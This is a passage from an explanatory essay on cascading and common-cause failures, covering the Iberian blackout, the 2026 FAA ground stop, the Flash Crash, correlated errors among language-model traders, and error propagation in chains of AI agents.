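Some of the sequence will probably remain unknown. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel's statement that it couldn't find out why some generators tripped before the blackout, because their owners had no recordings of the fault. Nobody can now sort all the early losses into plants that were faulty, because they were set to trip below the legal limit, and plants that tripped at the limit and were not. It is therefore uncertain how much of the blackout came from interactions between working parts.

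### Who was responsible

The panel left liability for national authorities to decide. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), had already maintained in June that its defence systems activated as planned, but that such systems can't isolate an incident of this kind. It also defended the procedure it had agreed with its French counterpart for damping the swings.

Spain's competition and energy regulator, the CNMC, has taken a harsher view. In April 2026 it opened proceedings over installations of Endesa, Naturgy, Iberdrola and Repsol, and over Red Eléctrica's role, as Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026) describes. The CNMC considered Red Eléctrica's alleged breaches more serious than the generators' because they could have harmed the system or third parties. But according to Diari Catalunya's *CNMC Opens Investigation into Red Eléctrica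 and Energy Giants for 2025 Blackout*, it added that none of the breaches is enough to attribute the blackout to the company concerned.

The number of cases later grew to 56. Three concern alleged very serious breaches, one by Red Eléctrica and two by nuclear plant operators. Diari Catalunya's *Nuclear Power Plants Under Scrutiny After Blackout and CNMC Investigations* quotes the industry body Foro Nuclear, which denies that the nuclear cases are related to the blackout. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported that the CNMC had set the first proposed fines, for minor breaches, by early December 2026. The CNMC expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026).

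Legal blame is hard to match to physical cause in a case like this. A regulator can fine a company for a wrong setting even if the blackout would have happened with the correct one, but it can't fine anyone for obeying a rule that allowed 435 kilovolts. That rule may have contributed more to the blackout than many of the breaches did.

### The ground stop of November 2026

On Friday 13 November 2026, the FAA halted departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop since September 2001. The agency's account appears in Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, instability spread across 17 of the 22 en route centres, which direct aircraft between airports. Traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but said the stop did not directly cause all of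 them. It found no sign of a cyberattack, and officials have not attributed the failure to AI.

The trouble came from routine modernisation. L3Harris, the contractor that owns and operates the network carrying radio and radar signals for air traffic control, is moving it from copper lines to fibre. That afternoon its technician installed a new device at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The network then received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, a light load for modern equipment but enough to destabilise older equipment across the country. In its early findings, the FAA also linked the trouble to a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. The network settled once L3Harris had blocked both sites.

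The people involved agree that there was a flood of messages but disagree about why it began. On 30 November L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which the change from copper to fibre had made worse. It has asked a manufacturer it didn't name for a software change. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which makes the device at El Dorado, replied that the device "performed exactly as it was configured and did not fail" and that nobody had asked HPE for new software (Burke, *L3Harris Technologies*, 2026). HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, called the device a bridge between old and new kinds of circuit, not a router, and said it had an unneeded multicasting feature switched on (Ryan, *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage*, 2026). Cisco, which made the network's older routers, has declined to comment.

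The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave a House committee a fuller account on 1 December. A technician had first tried and failed to install the equipment on 21 October, according to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). On 13 November the device again wouldn't configure properly, because the main fibre line had a fault that nobody had found. The technician "ultimately forced it through", which set off the flood on a backup copper line. Bedford described both a bad installation and a design flaw that nobody noticed until "three different elements combined exactly at the same time".

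The next day, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told a Senate panel that he blamed a misconfigured router for a loop of data that overwhelmed the network, according to Associated Press' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026). He also faulted L3Harris for poor monitoring and conceded that the FAA should have supervised the company better. His department later asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris's testing, installation and monitoring, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). L3Harris welcomed the investigation but disputed Duffy's claim that it had not handed over test logs.

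It still isn't clear which manufacturer has to change its software, or whether anyone had tested the two kinds of equipment together on a line with a fault. If Bedford is right, the accident needed a damaged line, an unfortunate configuration and a hidden incompatibility at once, which is close to what Perrow described. If Duffy's simpler account is right, a contractor made a mistake and didn't notice its effects. HPE's statement fits either account, because a device can follow its configuration exactly even when the configuration is wrong.

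The FAA had also installed 68 similar devices without trouble. That is good evidence that the device usually works, but much weaker evidence about rare combinations. If one installation in 70 had the dangerous combination, there would still be about a 38% chance of 68 successes in a row.

In a 2009 article on the theories of Perrow and his critics, Leveson and several colleagues argued that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers deliberately kept the coupling loose. The designers divided the sky into sectors with limited handovers between them, and aircraft stay far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. The ground stop showed a different kind of coupling. Although the sectors were separate in the air, their radios and radar shared a network, and the flood passed through it.

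Even so, none of the accounts mentions a crash. The FAA could stop departures and let the aircraft already in the air land, which gave its engineers nearly five hours to find the fault. Because aircraft on the ground can wait, the agency could loosen the coupling of the whole system. This disrupted thousands of flights, but air travel stayed safe even while the network was unreliable. Operators in Spain had no similar option because generation has to match demand from moment to moment. Their cascade went from the first sharp rise in voltage to separation from the European grid in less than 90 seconds.

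### Organisations that seldom fail

Air traffic control was also one of the main examples researchers used to answer Perrow. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that run hazardous technology with very few serious accidents. Besides the FAA's controllers, they observed a Californian electricity company and the crews of two US Navy aircraft carriers. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick developed the work with Roberts.

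Researchers who studied aircraft carriers responded most directly to Perrow's claim that no organisation can be both centralised and decentralised. The carriers seemed to be both. Officers ran routine work through a strict chain of command, but when the flight deck became busy, authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem. Even a junior sailor could halt a landing that looked unsafe. Weick argued in 1987 that shared training and culture make this possible, because people who have absorbed the same assumptions can decide on their own and still act consistently. The researchers also found that crews treated small errors as warnings and constantly checked each other's work.

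This is good evidence that organisation makes a large difference, and that Perrow was too quick to treat his dilemma as insoluble. But the researchers chose the organisations because they had done well, so the studies can't show how many others with similar habits failed. A navy also doesn't have to make a profit, so the commercial pressure that reduces safety margins in Rasmussen's model is much weaker on a carrier than at an aircraft manufacturer. And a crew can only correct a fault that develops slowly enough to notice. Shared culture would have helped little in the 21 seconds between the transformer trip near Granada and the last of the three big losses of generation.

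In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two schools' theories against the history of US nuclear weapons. He chose a case that should have favoured the reliability researchers, since the military had strict discipline, ample money and strong reasons to avoid an accident, and no accidental war had happened. But he found a long series of near misses in the archives.

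On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. The guard shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the order for fighters with nuclear weapons to take off. The pilots believed that a war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway and signalled to them to stop.

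An alarm meant to protect the bases had come close to launching armed aircraft. Sagan concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better, and that backup systems can create dangers of their own. He also argued that the organisation learned less from near misses than it could have, because officers often had reasons to conceal them or blame them on one person. The reliability school had relied on such learning.

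La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had turned his group's observations into a theory the group had never held. The Berkeley researchers had described how some organisations achieve very good safety records, and had not promised that good management would prevent every accident. This narrows the disagreement a good deal, since La Porte accepted that accidents were possible and Perrow didn't think they were frequent. The remaining question is how often accidents happen, which a collection of near misses can't settle. Each near miss shows that the danger was real and that something stopped it, in this case an officer in a car.

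### Measuring complexity, and ordinary causes

Perrow sorted industries into his categories by judgement, without a scale that two observers could use to place a refinery or a computer network and expect to agree. That makes the theory hard to test, because someone who knows that a plant has exploded may judge its interactions to be more complex than they seemed beforehand. Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia pointed out in 2009 that reliability theory has a similar problem. A follower of Perrow can say that an organisation with no accidents hasn't run for long enough, while a reliability researcher can say that an organisation that has an accident had already stopped being a high-reliability organisation.

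In 2001, Frederick Wolf devised a measure of complexity for US oil refineries and found that the more complex ones had more accidental releases of hazardous substances. This supports Perrow's theory, though a complex refinery also has more equipment that can leak for ordinary reasons. Coupling is easier to measure, at least in part, because an analyst can compare how long a disturbance takes to spread with how long people or machines need to stop it. Spain's operators could not connect reactors by hand in the minute or so available. Automatic switching, which the panel recommended, would have reduced coupling by this measure without making the grid simpler.

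The most damaging criticism comes from the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who argued that many of the accidents had ordinary causes and that even Three Mile Island was not the unforeseeable surprise Perrow described. In 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned that this could uncover a core, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Perrow later accepted that some of the best-known disasters of the 1980s, including Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, were not the kind of accident he had described, and blamed them on leaders who had not tried hard enough.

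If Hopkins is right, most organisations would gain more from passing on warnings than from simplifying their systems, though they can do both. At Three Mile Island, the earlier incident in Ohio made the combination foreseeable, but the misleading light and the water-level instrument still gave the operators a false picture of the reactor. A better message from Ohio would have helped mainly by explaining why that picture was false.

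The ground stop may have had an ordinary cause too. Hanson mentions an FAA outage in 2009 that delayed 820 flights. The department's inspector general traced it to a router misconfigured by a technician from Harris, a predecessor of L3Harris. A similar mistake could explain why the flood began in Arkansas in 2026, but investigators would still have to explain why it could spread through the network to 17 control centres.

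## When many automated systems react to the same signal

The FAA's ground stop affected 17 control centres because they all relied on one network. Automated systems can fail together for two reasons that people often confuse. They may react to one another, as the two pricing programs did, so that each one's action changes the next one's input. Or they may fail alike because they share a flaw, an input or a supplier, which is called a common-cause failure. One test is whether the systems would still have failed together if nothing had connected them. The two pricing programs would have been harmless on separate marketplaces, whereas the two inertial units on Ariane 5 would have shut down even if neither could detect the other.

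The remedies differ too. Slowing the systems' reactions does nothing about a bug they all contain, and buying the systems from different suppliers does little if each one sells whenever the price falls.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell a further 5–6% within minutes, according to the official summary in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010). Most prices recovered in about half an hour. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, published the findings of their joint investigation that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

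At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program that tried to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The Trade's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun* reports that the company had sold a similar amount once in the previous year, but with settings that also took account of price and time. That sale took more than five hours and this one took about 20 minutes, according to the joint report.

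The rule makes sense in ordinary conditions, when a busier market usually has more buyers and volume is a fair proxy for how much the market can absorb. Figures in *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, imply that about 5,900 E-mini contracts changed hands per minute on the three previous days. At that pace the program would have sold about 530 a minute and needed well over two hours to finish.

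But many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much. They soon resold the contracts, often to each other. Each resale added to the volume without adding anyone who wanted to keep the contracts, and the selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) identifies this loop as the central point of the report.

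Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands m times within a minute, counting the first sale. Selling 100 contracts then adds 100m to the volume, and the program sells 9% of that, or 9m more contracts. If m is 5, the first 100 sales lead to 45 more, then about 20, and the total volume settles at 1.8 times what it would have been without the program. If m is 10, it settles at ten times what it would have been. If m is above about 11, the volume grows without limit because each round of sales is larger than the last, as in a cascade with a spread factor above 1.

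Nobody has measured m for that afternoon. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* includes a passage from the report stating that high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 but added only about 200 to their holdings. That is about 135 contracts traded for each one kept. The ratio shows how far volume had diverged from the willingness to buy, but it is not an estimate of m, because not all of the contracts came from the fund and the burst was much shorter than the minute the program looked back over.

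By 2:45:28, the orders waiting to buy E-minis covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. Trading then paused automatically for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

The second crisis was in individual shares. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, noted that Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture kept falling after the futures had turned upwards. Many firms that normally quote prices had programs that stopped trading after a sudden large move so that staff could check the data. This was prudent for any one firm, but so many did it at once that hardly anyone was left to buy when small investors' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level, were triggered. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40, some at a penny.

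### What started it

The press identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, which denied that it had disrupted the market. In a statement in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the company argued that the market easily absorbs trades of this size and that the E-mini had risen during its sale. The joint report's figures partly support the second point. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so it sold the other 40,000 while prices were mostly recovering. Heavy selling alone was therefore not enough to cause a crash, and the number of buyers left in the market also mattered.

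Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that Eric Hunsader, whose firm Nanex distributes market data, called the fund's program a red herring. Nanex argued that the program only placed orders that waited for a buyer, which would put less pressure on the price. But Menkveld and Yueshen, in a study that Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found that half of the program's orders were the kind that execute immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen suspect a different weakness, that traders who normally keep the E-mini's price in line with that of a fund tracking the same index may have stopped doing so. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found warning signs in the flow of orders hours before the crash.

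In 2015 US prosecutors accused a British trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year to fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing. His plea doesn't establish how much his orders mattered on 6 May. Most of these accounts differ on what triggered the crash, and they could all be compatible with the feedback loop between volume and selling.

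Kirilenko and colleagues had a record of every E-mini trade, including the accounts on both sides. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by their trading over the three days before the crash and labelled the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders. As a group, these traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500. A sale of 75,000 contracts was far more than the two groups could absorb. In *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle concluded that the fast traders' holdings were too small to have caused or prevented the crash, but that by quickly reselling contracts they probably made the fund's program do more damage.

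The fast traders' programs also did nothing unusual. The relation between their buying and price movements was the same during the crash as on the previous days, though it changed for the slower market makers. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, as prices fell steeply again. Selling quickly to keep holdings small is harmless when other buyers are waiting. The paper tracks only how holdings and prices moved together, so it can't establish what caused the fall. It also doesn't independently confirm the official account, which drew on an early version of the paper.

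### Failures with a shared cause

Engineers often protect against failure by adding spare systems. If five systems each fail 5% of the time and fail independently, all five fail together with probability 0.05⁵, or about 3 times in 10 million. Now suppose a tenth of each system's failures come from a cause that affects all five, such as a bad update. That cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.05, so all five fail together about 5 times in 1,000. This is 16,000 times as often as before, even though each system is just as reliable.

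| Number of systems | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 142 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 196 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 200 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 200 |

Once there are three systems, adding more backups barely reduces the risk. Halving the shared causes of failure would halve it, but an engineer who tests the systems one at a time can't tell which causes are shared.

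On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike found that a new type of detection rule expected 21 inputs while the software supplied 20. Earlier rules of this type accepted anything in the last position, so the mismatch had done no harm in tests or in use. The new update was the first to check the 21st input, which made the software try to read memory it should not have. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers could no longer start properly and staff had to repair them by hand.

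Sending updates to every customer at once was a reasonable goal, because new attacks spread quickly and a computer without the latest rules is vulnerable. But it also exposed every customer to the same mistake. No computer passed the fault to another, so the spread factor between them was zero, and a model of contagion would have predicted one crash. Other failures followed, though. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling system couldn't catch up with the disruption.

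### Errors that don't average out

Many systems fail by degrees, as when a hundred trading programs each misjudge a share's value a little. If their errors are independent, the errors largely cancel and the average is accurate. Suppose each error has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the average over N systems is then

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

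The formula comes from adding N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing by N², which gives ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N. Adding systems shrinks only the second term, so the variance can never fall below ρσ². With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.3, the variance is 0.37 for ten systems and 0.307 for a hundred, compared with 0.1 and 0.01 for independent ones. Any number of these correlated systems reduces the variance no more than 1/ρ independent systems would, or about 3.3 in this case.

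For language models, the correlation seems to be large. In 2025, Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that when two of them were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Some of the excess may come from tempting wrong answers, which attract people as well. Goel and colleagues found that same year that such agreement increases with capability. Wang and Saxena cite work in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, which would correspond to a ρ of about 0.7.

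Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured the correlation between language models' trading decisions. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios that varied recent price movements, analysts' opinions and the gap between the share's price and its true value, and averaged each model's five answers per scenario. They then subtracted the part of each model's trading that the gap explained and compared the remainder, its response to everything else, across all 21 pairs of models.

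These remainders were more alike in pairs of models that scored higher on general capability tests. A pair's average capability and whether its models shared a provider together explained 48% or 58% of the variation in similarity between pairs, depending on the capability test. The variance of a single model's remainder was 0.021, and averaging across models could not reduce it below 0.010. Averaging any number of these models therefore reduces the variance at most about as much as averaging two independent ones would.

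Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to how alike they behaved. Ross and colleagues conclude that using more providers does not address the main source of correlation, because strong models from different companies behaved more alike than weak models from the same one. If that is right, a regulator who counts suppliers would overestimate how diverse the models are.

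The evidence for the finding that the provider doesn't matter is weak, though. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company, too few to rule out a sizeable effect. Each model also appears in six pairs, which makes the 21 results less independent than the usual statistics assume. And weaker models may answer more erratically, which would make their remainders look unrelated even if the models shared the same underlying habits. The link with capability is easier to believe, and it agrees with Goel's result.

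### Markets of AI traders

Ross and colleagues also put models into a simulated market with one share and 100 rounds of trading. The share's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through, and dropped to 90 after two thirds. The other traders bought and sold at random. In each run, all the AI traders were copies of the same model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

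When the models had an accurate, slightly noisy estimate of the true value, adding more of them made the market better. With AI traders only, the price was on average 1.3 to 2.1 away from the true value, and it was further off in the market with random traders. Correlation did no harm here because the traders agreed on an estimate that was close to the true value.

The result reversed when every trader also received eight comments in every round claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. The average gap between price and value rose with the share of AI traders, and reached five to seven times the gap in a market with only random traders. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders moved the price towards the true value, compared with 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini. With neutral comments, all of the models' orders had moved the price towards the true value.

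This clearly demonstrates a common cause, but it doesn't quite establish what the paper's title suggests. No experiment compared a market of strong, similar models with one of weak, dissimilar ones, and copies of a weak model also share their mistakes. The comments all told the traders to use the lower estimate, so the test partly measures obedience. The paper also has no comparison with human traders who received the same comments.

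Wang and Saxena simulated a market in which both mechanisms operate. They first asked three models (gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash) what to do with 300 shares in 108 situations, three times each. The situations differed in the recent price change, whether the position had already lost money, and whether a headline reported that the company was under SEC investigation. Simulated agents then traded using probabilities taken from these answers. In the simulation, 400 AI agents deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%.

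A false headline produced a common-cause failure in a simulated market. DeepSeek and Gemini agents sold every time they saw it, and Luna agents sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they nearly always sold their whole position. Without AI agents, the headline lowered the price by 0.1%. With 100 DeepSeek agents, the price fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs, and with 200 it fell that far in 92% of runs. With 300 or more agents of any of the three models, it fell that far in every run.

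The deeper crash came from agents reacting to falling prices. In this test there was no headline, and an outside trader sold 220,000 shares in five minutes. DeepSeek agents that had already lost money often sold after a large fall, and did so in 89% of cases when the price was down 6%. Their sales pushed the price lower, which led other DeepSeek agents to sell.

| Agents in the market | Deepest fall with DeepSeek | With Gemini | With Luna |
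|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 400 | 17.3% | 10.8% | 9.2% |
| 800 | 23.7% | 11.6% | 9.2% |

Luna never traded on price changes alone, so a population of Luna agents can't amplify a crash, though it can start one after a false headline. The 17.3% fall therefore reflects one model's habits rather than those of AI traders in general. In a population with equal numbers of all three models, the fall was 12.8%.

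Wang and Saxena also replayed a 2013 message from the Associated Press's hacked account, which falsely reported explosions at the White House. DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold, while Luna nearly always held and usually responded that the report needed confirmation. But all three sold every time on a fake press release from 2000 that had cost Emulex $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes. Using different models therefore protects a market only against signals that the models treat differently. The makers' names are a poor guide to which signals those are, and the only way to find out is to test the models together.

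### When reactions become a common cause

Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, analyse both mechanisms mathematically. They measure risk by *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes. Suppose a flaw in a shared model has a 1% chance of making every agent lose 100. The expected loss is 1 per agent, but the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes is 20, because the flaw accounts for a fifth of those outcomes. Agents' separate mistakes average out as the number of agents grows, but the shared flaw's expected shortfall stays at 20 per agent.

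The model then adds interaction between agents. If each agent adds a fraction r of its peers' average harm to its own, the average harm across the population is multiplied by 1/(1 − r), so r = 0.5 doubles it. When r is constant, interaction only magnifies the existing harm. A large population with no shared flaw does more harm than it would without interaction, but the amount is predictable.

Nagaraj and Lee's most interesting result concerns agents that defer to each other more under stress. Suppose each agent causes a harm of 1 by itself, and r is 0.2 in calm conditions but 0.8 in a crisis. The average harm is then 1.25 in calm conditions and 5 in a crisis. All the agents move between these levels together, even if no two share a model, data or a supplier. Their interaction has become a common cause of harm, and buying different models does not remove it. Dividing the agents into groups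 that face separate conditions would remove it, but Nagaraj and Lee accept that this is impossible in a market-wide panic.

The theorem depends on the conjecture that r rises in a crisis. The nearest evidence is a 2025 experiment in which Hansen and Lee gave language models a herding test originally run on financial professionals. The models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the humans, and copied the crowd against it less often. But when instructed to maximise profit, they began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable. So r seems to depend on the operator's instructions, and nobody has tested whether it rises under stress.

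Hansen and Lee also found that the models shared a sensitivity to colour. When the signals used red for good news and green for bad, about a quarter of the models' decisions became outright errors, although the stated probabilities were the same. Nagaraj and Lee's main policy advice is to limit how far many institutions depend on any single model. That would help against a flaw in one model, but not against an association that most models have learned from human writing.

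### From simulated markets to real ones

A simulation can show that a mechanism follows from its assumptions and which of them matter, but not how often a real market will meet them. In Wang and Saxena's market, the size of the 9.2% fall depends on how strongly they assumed informed traders would respond to a low price. The outside seller sells about 733 shares per second, and traders who know the true value is $100 buy 80 shares per second for every dollar the price is below it, so the price falls until the gap is about $9.2. When Wang and Saxena doubled these traders' demand, the same sale lowered the price by 4.6%, or by 8.6% with 400 DeepSeek agents.

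The direction of the effect is more robust than its size. In all 15 variations with the DeepSeek agents, 400 agents deepened the outside crash by at least 3.5 percentage points. The headline crash was sensitive to timing. The agents normally all made a decision within the same four minutes. When each agent instead had its own interval of between one and ten minutes, the market crashed in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but still crashed in 97% of runs with 600. Real agents don't share a clock, but many of them might respond at once to a news alert.

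The simulated market is also small. Selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%, which is typical of a thinly traded stock but far more than the same sale would move the E-mini. In a market five times as deep, it took about 1,500 agents to cause a headline crash. That is around 1% of the AI-agent accounts that the brokerage Robinhood reported in September 2026, but all 1,500 would have to hold the same stock and follow the same model's decisions.

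A real crash could also be worse than the simulated one because the simulation's informed traders never run out of money and never stop buying. In 2010, many of the firms that might have bought switched off their programs. Ross and colleagues acknowledge similar limits, including that the simulation has only one share and its traders don't adapt. In a real market, someone who noticed that AI traders were selling on a false story could profit by buying from them, which would soften the fall. Someone who knew the AI traders would react this way could also profit by spreading a false story to cause a fall.

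Researchers can reasonably conclude from these studies that AI traders with similar habits can crash a market that would have absorbed the same shock without them, but not that 400 agents would nearly double the next crash. Better evidence would require brokers' records of which model made each trade. With those records, a day when a company updated its model would be a natural experiment, because many accounts would change their behaviour at once for a reason unrelated to the market. Even that might leave some questions open, because researchers had a record of every E-mini trade on 6 May 2010 and still disagree about what started the crash.

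## Cascades in deployments of AI agents

The AI traders in those simulations influenced one another only through a price. In a *multi-agent system*, AI agents pass work or messages to one another, mostly as text. One agent's answer becomes part of the next one's input, so an agent passes on its mistakes in the same form as correct information.

### How an error comes to look confirmed

Suppose a company uses four AI agents to pay its suppliers. A reading agent takes the amount from each invoice, a bookkeeping agent enters it in the ledger, a reporting agent turns the ledger into a weekly summary, and a payment agent sends the money. As a precaution, the payment agent pays only if the ledger and the summary agree. One day the reading agent misreads $1,840 as $18,400. The bookkeeping agent enters the wrong amount in the ledger, and the reporting agent copies it into the summary. Because the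 two records agree, the payment agent sends the supplier ten times what the company owes.

Only the reading agent made a mistake. The precaution would have worked if the two records had come from separate readings of the invoice, but both came from the same one. Suppose, for example, that a question has two equally likely answers and each source is right nine times in ten. The odds that a single source is right are 9 to 1. If three independent sources agree, the odds are 729 to 1, so they are wrong about once in 730 cases. If two of the three only copied the other, the odds are still 9 to 1, and an agent that counts the copies as independent sources underestimates the chance of error by a factor of 73.

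A finished sentence also doesn't show how much evidence there was for it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecast that several agents produced in sequence. The later agents settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another case, agents criticised each other's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. These are single cases, so they are evidence that the mechanism occurs but not of how often it does.

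An error becomes harder to undo once an agent acts on it. If an agent pays a supplier by mistake, the company can correct its ledger in a minute, but it has to ask the supplier for the money back. The error becomes a cascade if the payment empties an account that a payroll agent draws on, because salary payments then fail even though the payroll agent had the right figures.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

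If an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and any error spoils the result, a 100-step task succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. A check after every step that catches and repairs nine errors in ten lowers the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1%, which raises the probability of success to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90%.

| Steps | No check | Check repairs half of errors | Check repairs nine in ten |
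|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8% | 61% |

This assumes the check never damages a correct step. If it wrongly changes one correct step in 200, the success rate for 100 steps drops from 90% to 55%. A checking agent that rewrites too much can therefore cancel most of its benefit.

The calculation also assumes that every task is equally hard. Suppose half the tasks are easy and have no errors, while the other half have errors in 2% of steps. The average reliability per step is still 99%, but 57% of the tasks now succeed, because the errors are concentrated in tasks that would mostly have failed anyway. The average error rate per step therefore poorly predicts how many tasks will fail.

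The least realistic assumption is that any error spoils the result, because later steps can correct earlier ones. In software, as Reid and colleagues note, a program can verify a coding agent's output, so errors surface quickly. Long-term planning has no such test, and an early error compounds over every later step.

One equation describes both situations. Let e be the number of wrong claims in a document that agents revise in turn. Each agent leaves a fraction a of the wrong claims uncorrected and adds b new ones, so the next version has ae + b. If a is below 1, the number settles at b/(1 − a), regardless of where it started. With a = 0.5 and b = 3, the number of wrong claims falls from 20 to 13, then to 9.5, and eventually approaches 6. With a = 0.9 and the same b, the number rises slowly from 20 toward 30. If agents build further false claims on the ones they receive, a can exceed 1, and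 the number then grows until little in the document is right.

### Chains that reduce errors

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) used an equation of this form and then measured *hallucinations*, which are false or unsupported claims in a language model's output, in chains of agents. They ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. They split every answer into single claims and gave the answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1, based partly on reference facts and partly on a language model's judgement.

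Errors mostly shrank, despite the paper's title. In the chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Of the claims that the researchers traced from one agent to the next, 35.2% were errors that the next agent corrected, 19.4% were errors it weakened, and only 7.3% were errors it made worse.

The fall partly reflects which models were in the chain. The paper's averages imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in these runs, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B last, and Llama might have scored better than GPT-5.3 on its own. A separate test tried all six orders. In the two where GPT-5.3 wrote last, the final scores were 0.326 and 0.338, compared with about 0.418 when it wrote first. GPT-5.3 therefore did better when it wrote after other models' drafts, but the improvement was about 0.09 rather than 0.15.

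The chains also lost correct information. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over three agents, partly because agents deleted some claims and "corrected" others that had been right. A single agent working alone was slightly more accurate, at 0.792.

The topics probably made correction easier as well. A model can correct a false statement about photosynthesis because it learned the right answer in training, but the bookkeeping agent can't learn from training what one supplier's invoice says. Jamshidi and colleagues' result therefore applies best to errors about public knowledge, and much less to errors about facts that only one agent has seen.

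### Predicting where errors spread

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, gave three Qwen models questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They arranged the agents in six ways, including a sequence, a vote and a debate, and ran each question twice under the same settings, once with a planted error and once without.

Accuracy fell by 16–27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, when all the agents received material containing the error, and by about 2–4 points when only one agent did. Other agents still have the right information to contradict an isolated error, but none do when the error is shared, as in any common-cause failure. The drop also depended on how the agents were arranged. With one of the smaller models, a shared error reduced accuracy from 38% to 8% in a mesh of interconnected agents, but from 34% to 28% in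 a group that revised its work in rounds.

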